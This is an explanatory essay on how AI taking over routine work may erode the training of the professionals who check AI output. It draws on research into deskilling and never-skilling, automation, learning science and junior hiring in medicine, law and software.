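# Training future expert checkers when AI does the work trainees learn from

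## What is the worry about training people to check AI?

A radiology resident is a qualified doctor who spends several years learning to read X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans while senior radiologists review the readings. Ten years ago the resident had only the images. Now the images increasingly come with output from an AI system, such as a highlighted spot, the measurements of a tumour or sometimes a draft interpretation. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes a trainee who studies a highlighted spot harder than they otherwise might and interprets it in a way that supports the software's label. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny *automation bias*. When the label is wrong, an experienced radiologist has a fair chance of noticing, having seen thousands of normal and thousands of abnormal scans. In another ten years, the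 hospital will expect today's resident to notice such errors as an experienced radiologist.

Lawyers, accountants and software engineers face a version of the same problem. Like doctors, they have traditionally learned on *routine cases*, the common, lower-stakes work that seniors give to juniors. AI now does many of these cases, but the professions still count on *expert checkers*, people who review AI output to find and correct its errors. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems at Helsinki's Hanken School of Economics, warns in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that future programmers may have little grasp of the foundations of coding without hands-on experience, and he says the same of accounting and law. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran experiments with software developers out of a similar concern that AI makes novices more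 productive but has an unclear effect on the skills they would need to supervise it.

### Two products of junior work

When a resident reads a chest X-ray, the hospital gets a report and the resident gets slightly better at reading chest X-rays, so hospitals never had to arrange that practice separately. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes a similar point about clinical work in general: a doctor who sees a patient applies existing knowledge, and the encounter may or may not also exercise the doctor's reasoning.

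AI can produce a report without the resident getting the practice of writing it. A report that software drafts and a resident approves may be as good as one the resident would have written, or better, and the hospital has no reason to complain about it. But the report does not show how much the resident learned from the case.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how a resident traditionally plans treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. The resident interprets the images, examines the patient, forms a diagnosis, weighs the alternatives and proposes a plan, and then the senior surgeon challenges the reasoning. If an AI system immediately classifies the fracture, recommends ways of fixing it and predicts the outcomes, the resident may become very good at verifying answers but never learn to produce one. Verifying answers is an expert checker's job, but the article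 points to cases where that skill is not enough, because the patient does not resemble the population the model learned from or the data are incomplete. The resident then has to reason without a reliable answer to start from.

### Deskilling, never-skilling, mis-skilling and false proficiency

*Deskilling*, the oldest of four terms that recur in this debate, is the loss of a skill through disuse. Rinta-Kahila's team found a clear case among accountants who had relied on an automated (but not AI) accounting system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In medicine, the usual example is a Polish study of colonoscopy specialists who had worked with AI.

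*Never-skilling* is the failure to build a skill because AI did the work during training. In The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma*, Vikram Palit, a paediatrician who teaches at Western Sydney University, describes a medical student who named the correct diagnosis in a teaching case but couldn't suggest any alternatives. Teachers met students like this long before AI, so the anecdote illustrates the concept but doesn't show that AI is the cause.

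*Mis-skilling* is learning an AI's error as if it were correct. Suppose the radiology software regularly mistakes a harmless crossing of blood vessels for a nodule, a small growth in the lung. A resident who trusts it learns that nodules look like that, and keeps reporting these crossings as nodules even when the software is off. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, describes a learner who absorbs a biased association between a diagnosis and a patient's race or gender. Experienced professionals can also learn errors this way.

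*False proficiency* is performance that looks competent but holds up only while the AI is present. A resident might write accurate reports for three years at a hospital with good software, then do markedly worse after moving to one that has none. Staff at the first hospital might never have noticed a problem. *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, a blog post from the medical-education company OnlineMedEd, quotes a description of the trainee who "logs the hours but bypasses the mental work".

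One obvious way to expose false proficiency is to measure *unaided performance*, or how well a person does the task without AI. A single unaided test may still fail to separate deskilling from never-skilling, since a specialist who has forgotten and a trainee who never learned can get the same score. Greengrass suggests comparing how fast they improve afterwards. In memory studies, people relearn apparently forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the specialist should improve faster than the trainee with fresh exposure. This prediction still needs testing in clinical work. Greengrass also argues that seniors, like juniors, can fail to gain skills. A senior doctor is a novice when facing an unfamiliar disease, and an AI system that supplies the diagnosis straight away can prevent the doctor from learning about it.

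### The 2026 diagnosis from medical education

The fullest statement of the worry in medicine is "AI-induced never-skilling in medical education", by Ke and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as a Perspective, the journal's label for an article that argues a position. The word "never-skilling" was already in use; Greengrass credits earlier work by Berzin and Topol with introducing it alongside "deskilling" and "mis-skilling". Ke and colleagues added an account of how it might happen.

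They propose three processes, which Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises:

- Competency acquisition failure: the AI supplies the answers, so the student never has to develop the clinical reasoning that would produce them.
- Calibration deficit: the learner does not know when to trust the AI's output and when to verify it by other means.
- Metacognitive erosion: the learner stops stepping back to monitor their own reasoning, and so fails to recognise when they are uncertain.

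These could reinforce one another. A resident who forms no reading of a scan before seeing the software's has nothing to compare it with, and so cannot learn which kinds of scan the software tends to get wrong. A resident who has lost the habit of asking "how sure am I?" is also unlikely to look for a second source. Quinn similarly argues that a never-skilled learner is especially exposed to language models' confident falsehoods, because the learner has no independent reference for testing a plausible answer.

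Quinn lists four ideas from research on learning that the Perspective draws on for theoretical support. Desirable difficulties are conditions that make practice harder but help people retain what they practise. Deliberate practice is effortful repetition aimed at particular weaknesses. Cognitive load theory concerns the limits of working memory and what they imply for teaching. The expertise-reversal effect is the finding that guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even disruptive once they know more. This last finding is a little hard to reconcile with the others, because it seems to imply that beginners benefit most from help. The Perspective's case therefore depends heavily on distinguishing between kinds of help. An AI that gives the student the diagnosis removes the effort, while one that asks the student questions and criticises the answers may add to it.

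According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, Ke and colleagues write that there is no direct evidence for this worry from medical training, and that they argue from learning theory and early signals outside the clinic. The medical editor Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls their Perspective a risk model and a research agenda, "not a proven phenomenon".

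The paper nonetheless recommends that medical schools act before the harm is conclusively proven, and it offers a three-phase training plan. According to Quinn, the reason is that never-skilling may be hard to detect, and hard to reverse once a whole cohort of doctors has it. This argument has some merit, but it also calls for caution. If never-skilled trainees look normal when they work with AI, the theory is difficult to refute by watching ordinary practice. Testing trainees without AI would avoid this problem.

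Not all practising radiologists raise this worry. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had experience with AI. Seven raised the danger of depending on AI too much, mostly as a problem for the future. Two feared that residents who lean on AI throughout training would fail to develop diagnostic confidence and intuition, and one of them compared it to learning to drive only in automatic cars. Another radiologist instead expected AI to make them more alert, because they would want to catch its mistakes. The interviews lasted only about half an hour, so we can infer little about the views of those who did not mention a concern.

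### The operator in the control room

Engineers and psychologists knew this problem from industrial plants long before anyone applied it to medical students. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about control rooms in process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are commonly to check that the automatic system is working correctly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't.

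Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and unusual conditions call for more skill than average.

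The same goes for working out what is wrong. People recall knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by applying it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice, because without practical exercises people would understand little of what they were taught and remember even less. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day, and there was some concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The resident with the marked-up scans is in the position of those later operators.

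Bainbridge also thought the monitoring itself was a problem. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour without losing attention. Worse, the plant installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and weighs them faster, the operator can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor has "an impossible task" when human judgment was not good enough to make the decision originally.

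Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Not all of Bainbridge's argument carries over to radiology. Some of her operators waited for a rare failure and then had seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a radiologist reads scans continuously and can usually take a second look. Her point about watching a display where little happens may therefore matter less in radiology than her points about practice. She also raised her concern about later generations without giving data on operators who had never run a plant by hand.

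### The argument in five claims

Bainbridge's reasoning and the more recent warnings from medicine fit together into a single argument:

1. AI output needs human checking, because the systems make errors that matter.
2. Checking needs judgment. To see that an answer is wrong, a person must have some idea of what a right one would look like.
3. Professionals got that judgment from routine cases, which they worked through in large numbers under supervision.
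4. AI is taking those cases.
5. Nothing yet replaces them as a way of forming judgment.

If all five are true, future expert checkers will be less able than today's, and the decline may stay hidden until the seniors who trained without AI retire. But each of the five can be doubted.

Some researchers and AI companies reject the premise that people must check AI. According to The Medical Republic, they argue that doctors may not need to build up their own clinical reasoning once AI is good enough, just as nobody needs to steer by the stars once GPS exists. Others might accept the premise but hold that checking is a separate skill, which trainees could learn directly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in ultrasound, instead treats the ability to work without AI as essential to safe oversight, although it acknowledges that there is no direct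 evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

The history is also open to question. Much routine work may have been drudgery that taught juniors little after the first few dozen cases. AI may be taking less of it than people suppose, or leaving juniors with harder and more instructive work.

Education has adapted to new tools before. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin schoolchildren's mathematics. Schools protected the core skills and shifted their emphasis to higher-order reasoning, and the fear proved unfounded. The editorial also notes that the comparison may not hold for current AI systems, because they are moving into judgment and interpretation themselves.

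## How did routine cases build professional judgment?

The seniors who catch an AI's errors today learned on routine cases, but experience alone does not make someone a good judge. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when it does in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Klein had studied the impressive ones of people such as fire commanders, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. They adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. Recognition is reliable only if the environment is regular, so that the same cues tend to go with the same outcomes, and the person has had long practice in it with quick, unequivocal feedback.

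Many jobs fail one of these conditions. Practice will not teach a trader to predict a single stock's price, because the price already reflects whatever public information might have helped. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

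Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review that found real expertise among accountants and test pilots but poor performance among experienced court judges and clinical psychologists. The review put doctors, nurses and auditors in both groups. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such unevenness is typical, so whether routine work builds judgment should be asked separately for each task.

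### Many cases, with feedback

In a colonoscopy, the trainee first pushes the scope to the caecum, the pouch at the far end of the large intestine, and then draws it back slowly while looking for polyps. Ding, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, followed eight trainees in Beijing through their first 1,769 procedures. A supervisor took over the insertion whenever a trainee got stuck. The share of insertions that trainees completed alone rose from 63% to 96% with unsedated patients, and from 77% to 95% with sedated ones. The *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous polyp, did not improve in this way. It was 13% overall and fell during early training.

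Differences in feedback could explain this. A trainee knows at once when the scope has stopped advancing, but may never find out about a missed polyp. Ding and colleagues suggest instead that trainees may have inspected the bowel less carefully as they got faster. The team could not check this because most records lacked the withdrawal time.

Trainees often improve quickly at first when they learn to read medical images and traces. In *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation* (Waechter, Reading and colleagues, 2019), 314 first-year medical students diagnosed short recordings of heart rhythms and got feedback after each one. The study estimated from their exam results that a student needs 34 practice cases, or a little under two hours, to score 75%. In *Prostate MRI learning curves* (Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues, 2025), 14 trainees read 200 prostate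 scans, also with immediate feedback, and most of the improvement came within the first 75.

A trainee can learn to read a prostate scan in 75 cases, but radiologists train for years because they have to learn a great many such skills, each with its own learning curve. In Stegarescu and colleagues' study, experience with other scans did not transfer very well. Ten of the trainees were already in radiology, with a median of 2.7 years' experience, and the other four were urology trainees with no background in imaging, yet the two groups finished at about the same level. With so few trainees, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the radiology group. In *Development of competence in volumetric image interpretation in radiology residents*, scores on questions about three-dimensional scans rose from 20 after six months of training to 47 after two years and 66 after five.

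### Learning what normal looks like

Most routine cases turn out to be nothing serious. Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, cites a study of more than 42 million American emergency department visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. A junior doctor who sees many of these patients learns how harmless chest pain usually presents and can compare the dangerous cases with it.

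Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, so researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case doesn't fit the usual pattern as one mark of real expertise. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses, which suggests that people can learn some of what experienced nurses know without seeing every case themselves.

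There is some direct evidence that practice teaches people to recognise normal cases. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI*, readers who worked through a set of breast scans got no better at detecting cancer, but they improved at correctly clearing healthy scans. But in *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees* (Starvaggi, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026), trainees improved more at detecting fractures than at clearing normal X-rays, though about two thirds of the X-rays chosen for the set showed an injury.

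Ordinary work also mixes normal cases with abnormal ones, and different types of problem with each other. Mixing is a "desirable difficulty" that slows learners down at first but helps them in the long run. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) describe an experiment in which people learned the styles of 12 painters from six paintings each. Those who saw the painters mixed together were better at identifying the artist of a new painting than those who saw one painter at a time, probably because mixing drew attention to the differences. Most participants believed that seeing one painter at a time worked better. A resident's daily list of scans is also mixed, though nobody planned it as a teaching method.

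### Answering before seeing an answer

A resident who reads a scan before the senior does has to commit to an answer. People remember an answer or a procedure better in the long run if they produce it themselves than if someone shows it to them, which Bjork and Bjork call the *generation effect*. Even a wrong attempt can make later study more effective.

Their explanation distinguishes how well someone has learned something from how easily they can recall it at the moment. Current performance depends only on ease of recall. Someone who has just read the answer can recall it easily, but practising what already comes easily adds less lasting knowledge than retrieving it with effort. This is why people misjudge their own learning. It would also help explain false proficiency, since a trainee with the AI's answer on the screen always has easy access to it.

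Nguyen points out that a trainee doctor who starts by asking an AI for the likeliest diagnoses gets no practice in coming up with them. Kahneman and Klein's discussion of *anchoring* suggests that the AI's diagnosis could also sway a trainee who has not yet formed an opinion. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 go on to estimate a far higher price than people who are first asked about $30,000. They also confidently deny that the first number influenced them.

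According to *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020), difficulty becomes undesirable when learners lack the background to respond to it successfully, so the right amount depends on what they already know. A law trainee in their first week, for example, gains little from trying to draft a shareholder agreement from scratch. Bjork and Bjork also praise Florida International University's law school, which rebuilt its teaching around methods such as self-testing. Its bar exam pass rate rose from about fifth among Florida's law schools to first in most recent exams, although its students' entering credentials would have predicted a lower rank. This is encouraging, but it is one school without a control group, and a bar exam tests only part of what a lawyer needs.

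### Making mistakes and fixing them

The education researcher Manu Kapur went further and gave pupils problems they would almost certainly fail to solve. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes an experiment in which 133 Singaporean pupils aged 14 and 15 learned about standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Some had conventional lessons, in which the teacher explained the method before they practised it. The others first spent two periods in groups of three, without help, inventing a way to measure which of three footballers had scored most consistently over 20 years. Each group came up with six solutions on average, but none found the standard formula. The teacher then compared their solutions and explained the formula.

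In a test the next day, the pupils who had failed first did the calculations as well as the others, understood the concept better, and were better at adapting it to a problem they had not studied. Pupils who had produced more solutions learned more. Kapur argues that the failed attempts made pupils use what they already knew and prepared them to see why the formula has the form it does. Researchers report in Times Higher Education that their meta-analysis of 53 studies, mostly of secondary pupils and undergraduates, also found large benefits. However, these studies come from classrooms, and the method includes a teacher who explains the right answer afterwards.

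Software developers learn from mistakes that they discover quickly. A junior developer writes a function, runs it, gets an error message and has to find out which assumption was wrong. The failure is hard to miss, though the junior may still need a colleague to explain the underlying concept. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, bears directly on what happens when AI removes this struggle.

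### Responsibility that grows in steps

At work, unlike in Kapur's classroom, a mistake may harm a patient or lose a client money. Apprenticeships deal with this by controlling what beginners may do. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger called this *legitimate peripheral participation*, in which newcomers do real work but start with peripheral tasks. *Situated Learning* (1991) describes apprentice tailors in West Africa who learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They started with buttons and hems, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally learned to cut the cloth. This order kept serious failures rare, and apprentices already knew where a piece would go when they cut it.

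Lave and Wenger also describe a team of six on a US Navy ship who plotted its position as it came into harbour. New members began by taking depth readings and bearings, then moved through the jobs in the order that the information passed between them, until they could combine the readings on the chart. The person at the chart had therefore done the jobs that produced the readings. Edwin Hutchins, an ethnographer who studied the team, thought this had important consequences for its ability to detect and correct errors. If a machine had taken the bearings for the previous ten years, nobody at the chart would have had that experience.

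Professional training has a similar structure. The supervisors in Beijing let trainees attempt every insertion but stepped in when a trainee got stuck. In law, juniors have traditionally learned through research, drafting and document review, according to an article in LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. Partners can check this work before it reaches a client. Lave and Wenger's evidence comes from close observation, so it shows how people learned in the settings they studied, but not whether those people would have learned less in another way.

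### What losing most of the cases might do

The following formula illustrates, with invented numbers, how much a trainee might lose. N is the number of cases the trainee has worked through.

error rate = 30% × (N/100)^(−0.3)

After 100 cases the trainee gets 30% wrong, and after 1,000 about 15%. If AI takes 80% of those 1,000 cases, the trainee handles only 200 and gets about 24% wrong. The error rate is only about 60% higher than it would be after all 1,000, because early cases reduce errors the most.

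The formula's most important assumption is that trainees learn the same amount from every case. If better supervision makes each of the 200 remaining cases worth three of the old ones, the error rate is about 17.5%. If trainees learned nothing from the 800 lost cases, losing them does not raise the error rate.

The formula also assumes that trainees never forget and never stop improving. If skill instead levels off after about 75 cases, as it did for prostate scans, a trainee with 200 cases would be as good as one with 1,000. But the loss could be large if the cases are split equally among 20 conditions that the trainee must learn separately, because the trainee would see only ten cases of each condition instead of 50.

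### Did the drudgery teach anything?

Probably not every routine case taught something. Jordan Teague, a founding partner of the law firm Campbell Teague, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* (2026) that law firms never had a reliable system for training judgment. Partners bill by the hour, so time spent teaching costs them money. Juniors learned by opening an old document, saving it under a new name and revising it, and whether anyone explained their mistakes depended on who was free. Some lawyers who spoke to LSJ expect juniors to learn faster once AI takes over the grunt work. These are practitioners' opinions, without data on how well juniors learned before or after AI.

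Medicine has better evidence of the same problem. Waechter and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which only 37% of medical schools reported that their students formally interpreted more than ten full ECGs under supervision during their internal medicine rotation. They also cite three decades of research in which students, residents and practising doctors interpreted ECGs less well than they should. Starvaggi and colleagues note that orthopaedic training often lacks structured feedback. Lave and Wenger themselves warned that employers can use apprentices as cheap unskilled labour and keep them away from the work they came to learn.

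Bulk document review is probably the weakest case for the old system. A junior lawyer may mark thousands of emails as relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit and never hear which of those decisions were wrong. The junior may still learn what ordinary business correspondence looks like, which would help them notice a strange email. But without corrections, a junior who misunderstands what counts as relevant can repeat the mistake all week. The task would teach more if a senior lawyer rechecked a sample each day and discussed the errors with the junior.

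Routine work is most worth protecting when the available information points to the right answer, the junior commits to an answer, and a correction soon follows. Examples include a resident reading an emergency X-ray before a senior reviews it the same day, a junior lawyer drafting a contract that a partner then goes through line by line, and a developer finding a bug that stops the program from running. If the partner silently rewrites the contract instead, the client gets the same document, but the junior has to guess what was wrong with the draft.

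## How much of trainees' work is AI taking over?

A law firm might take on ten trainees a year and have them review contracts for clients who are buying companies. AI could take this work from them in three ways. The firm could hire only five trainees and let AI do the rest of the reviews (*lost posts*). It could hire all ten but have its senior lawyers use AI to review the contracts instead (*absorbed tasks*). Or the trainees could keep the reviews but ask AI which clauses are risky and pass on its answer (*outsourced thinking*).

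Payroll data would reveal only the lost posts. When tasks are absorbed or thinking is outsourced, the firm still employs ten trainees, who may look busy and productive. To detect absorbed tasks, someone would have to record whether trainees or AI did each task. Outsourced thinking is harder to detect, because the trainee's name is on the review whether the trainee or the AI did the reasoning.

Cutting trainee posts means fewer future expert checkers, though the trainees whom firms do hire may learn as much as before. If AI takes over some of trainees' tasks, or trainees rely on it to think for them, the number of checkers stays the same but they could be less able. Most published figures count jobs or users of AI, so nobody yet knows what share of routine cases trainees have lost.

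### Are junior posts disappearing?

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

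For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of junior posts have vanished.

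Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This matters for training because a graduate whom nobody hires never starts learning the skills that a 45-year-old keeps even after losing a job. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

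Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have been hurting young graduates, or AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people get from college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

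The timing raises another doubt. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 that year, so it can't have started a decline that was under way by the summer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They point out that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later fall is more than a return to normal.

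Canadian data give less support to the idea that AI is responsible. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't, although more weakly for young people. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covered a further study that the agency published in November 2026. Head Topics, which also covered the study that month, reported that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI too. The Bank of Canada did find a pattern like the American one: unemployed people have more trouble getting work in exposed occupations, but workers there are no more likely to lose or leave their jobs. However, the Bank was describing a change since 2019, three years before ChatGPT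 was released.

The French findings are similarly mixed. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reports signs of a slowdown in youth employment but concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect. It also reports that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. INSEE (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the US while the industry's output has grown. This would be expected if AI were doing some of the programming.

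Firms are probably hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI than they otherwise would, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Even in the American data, most junior posts in these occupations still exist. Training may therefore depend more on the work junior staff do than on the number of posts.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for juniors. Firms may not act on these expectations.

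The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity, either for standardised tasks or for tasks requiring professional judgment, assigned at random. Managers who imagined the standardised tasks were more willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Juniors have traditionally learned on this kind of work. Managers who imagined the tasks requiring judgment thought it slightly more important for a human to oversee the AI's output.

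### When seniors stop delegating

Senior software engineers used to hand minor bugs to juniors, partly because fixing one themselves would have taken an afternoon. With AI, the senior can fix it in minutes. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, call this *absorption*. In March 2026, they interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each: six senior engineers with at least six years in the industry, and eight students or recent graduates about to enter it.

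The seniors said that AI now handled much of the routine coding, initial debugging and documentation that juniors used to do. This soon led to job cuts at a startup founded by one of them, who let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He could not think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70). Yet he had started out doing this kind of grunt work as a part-time developer, and he credited it with getting him where he is. He also said that who will become the next senior is a serious problem that nobody has a solution to.

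One senior, at a large electronics company, saw little change. He could now do most of what juniors had done, but said that juniors' work and what they learned from it had stayed much the same, except that "AI now exists". Yu and Moon suggest that large companies may protect junior work through formal training programmes, whereas startups assign work in whatever way is most efficient. This is plausible, but they compared too few companies to test it. The senior may also have missed juniors outsourcing their thinking, because a junior who now asks AI to fix a bug instead of fixing it alone would seem to him to be doing the same job as before.

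The eight people about to enter the field could say little about how much of trainees' work AI was taking over, because they had not started yet. They talked mainly about university, where students already commonly let AI do their thinking. One student had wanted to do his assignments himself, but the rest of the class was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores, so he felt he had to use it too. He later compared two courses in which he had earned the same grade. He felt that he had learned much more in the machine learning course, and that the deep learning course had mostly made him better at using GPT.

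Yu and Moon found their participants through personal and professional contacts, and they make no claim about how common these experiences are. South Korea may also be an extreme case. Yu and Moon cite a survey in which 51.8% of Korean workers used AI for work, almost double the American rate, and press figures showing that job postings in the country's IT sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024. The interviews are evidence that AI does take over some trainees' work, and they describe how this happens.

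Law shows a similar pattern, but the evidence is less direct. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* cites a 2025 report on the legal market which found that firms had slowed their hiring of associates (junior lawyers) or shrunk their summer programmes, the internships through which they recruit. Firms might do either because they expect less business, rather than because of AI. Axios also mentions that Clifford Chance, one of the largest international firms, announced job cuts in 2025 and cited its growing use of AI, but the cuts were to business-services staff, so they are weak evidence about junior lawyers.

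The evidence that AI is doing juniors' tasks is somewhat better. The New York firm Paul, Weiss began testing AI tools in 2023 and now uses them in everyday work from drafting to document analysis, according to Axios. Sports Law Expert's *Study Warns AI Is Disrupting Traditional Training Model for Junior Lawyers* summarises a report based on the views of people in the profession, who say that AI is replacing much of the document review, due diligence and legal research that juniors learned from. They also describe juniors moving into advisory work earlier, sometimes before they have the experience to assess the risks. Neither source measures how the hours junior lawyers spend on review have changed since 2022. Law firms could probably work this out from their timesheets, which record what each lawyer works on.

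Tiffany Tucker, who runs career development at the University of Houston Law Center, told Axios that AI may create new legal jobs instead of erasing entry-level ones, and that students who can use it are becoming more attractive to employers. Even if she is right, AI could still change which tasks junior lawyers practise.

### What happened in robotic surgery

Surgical trainees lost much of their practice to robotic surgery before generative AI existed, though they kept their posts. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, described this in *Shadow Learning* (2019), which Yu and Moon cite as a precedent from another profession. He spent two years comparing traditional and robotic operations at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals about how surgeons learn.

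In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a resident takes part in the operation from early on and does more of it as they improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console without needing the resident's help. The surgeon can still let the resident take over, but this usually makes the operation slower. Beane found that residents got far less hands-on time at the console than in open surgery, and that gradually taking on more of the operation no longer worked well as a way to learn.

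A minority became competent anyway, in ways that training programmes did not officially approve of. They specialised in robotic technique early, and their general training suffered. They rehearsed outside the operating room, for example by watching recordings of operations. They also looked for chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules called for more. Nobody punished them, but Beane thought the result was bad for the profession, which got some highly specialised surgeons and too few experts overall.

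A surgeon controlled the robot's every movement, so it took over none of the thinking, but it let the senior surgeon operate without help. AI likewise lets the Korean engineer fix a bug without help. Beane's study also shows why it is not very reassuring that training posts survive. A hospital could have as many residents as before, all attending robotic operations, and most of them could still finish without having done enough of the operating themselves.

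### When residents keep the task

Residents still see patients and read scans, and hospitals have not cut residency posts the way technology firms have cut junior hiring. So in most of medicine, if AI takes over residents' work, it will most likely be because residents outsource their thinking to it.

Radiology is a partial exception, because software can also reduce how much reading people do. In a Swedish breast-screening trial (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), AI scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, then read most of the lower-risk images, which reduced readings by 44%. Every mammogram still had a human reader, and the trial was about screening, not training. But if a hospital dropped the readings it used to give to trainees, the trainees would lose mostly normal cases, which teach a reader what healthy tissue looks like.

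The figures for language models come from surveys of trainees. In *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, 1,124 of 2,850 first- and second-year residents in Japan (39%) said they used generative AI to look things up. *Large language model use in oral and maxillofacial surgery training* surveyed 81 residents and found that 52% used a language model at least once a month. Only six residents said they used one mainly for clinical work, while 31 used one mainly for private study or lectures. Seventy-nine of the 81 had received no formal guidance.

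Doctors who have finished training may use AI in clinical work more than trainees do. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports that 36 of 54 clinicians who look after inpatients at a large academic centre said in August and September 2025 that they used it in their practice. Use did not differ significantly by experience, although the researchers had expected less experienced clinicians to use it more. The share of all American physicians using some kind of AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, according to American Medical Association surveys cited in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools* (Garvey, 2025). Because use is rising quickly, any figure from 2025 is likely to be too low for late 2026.

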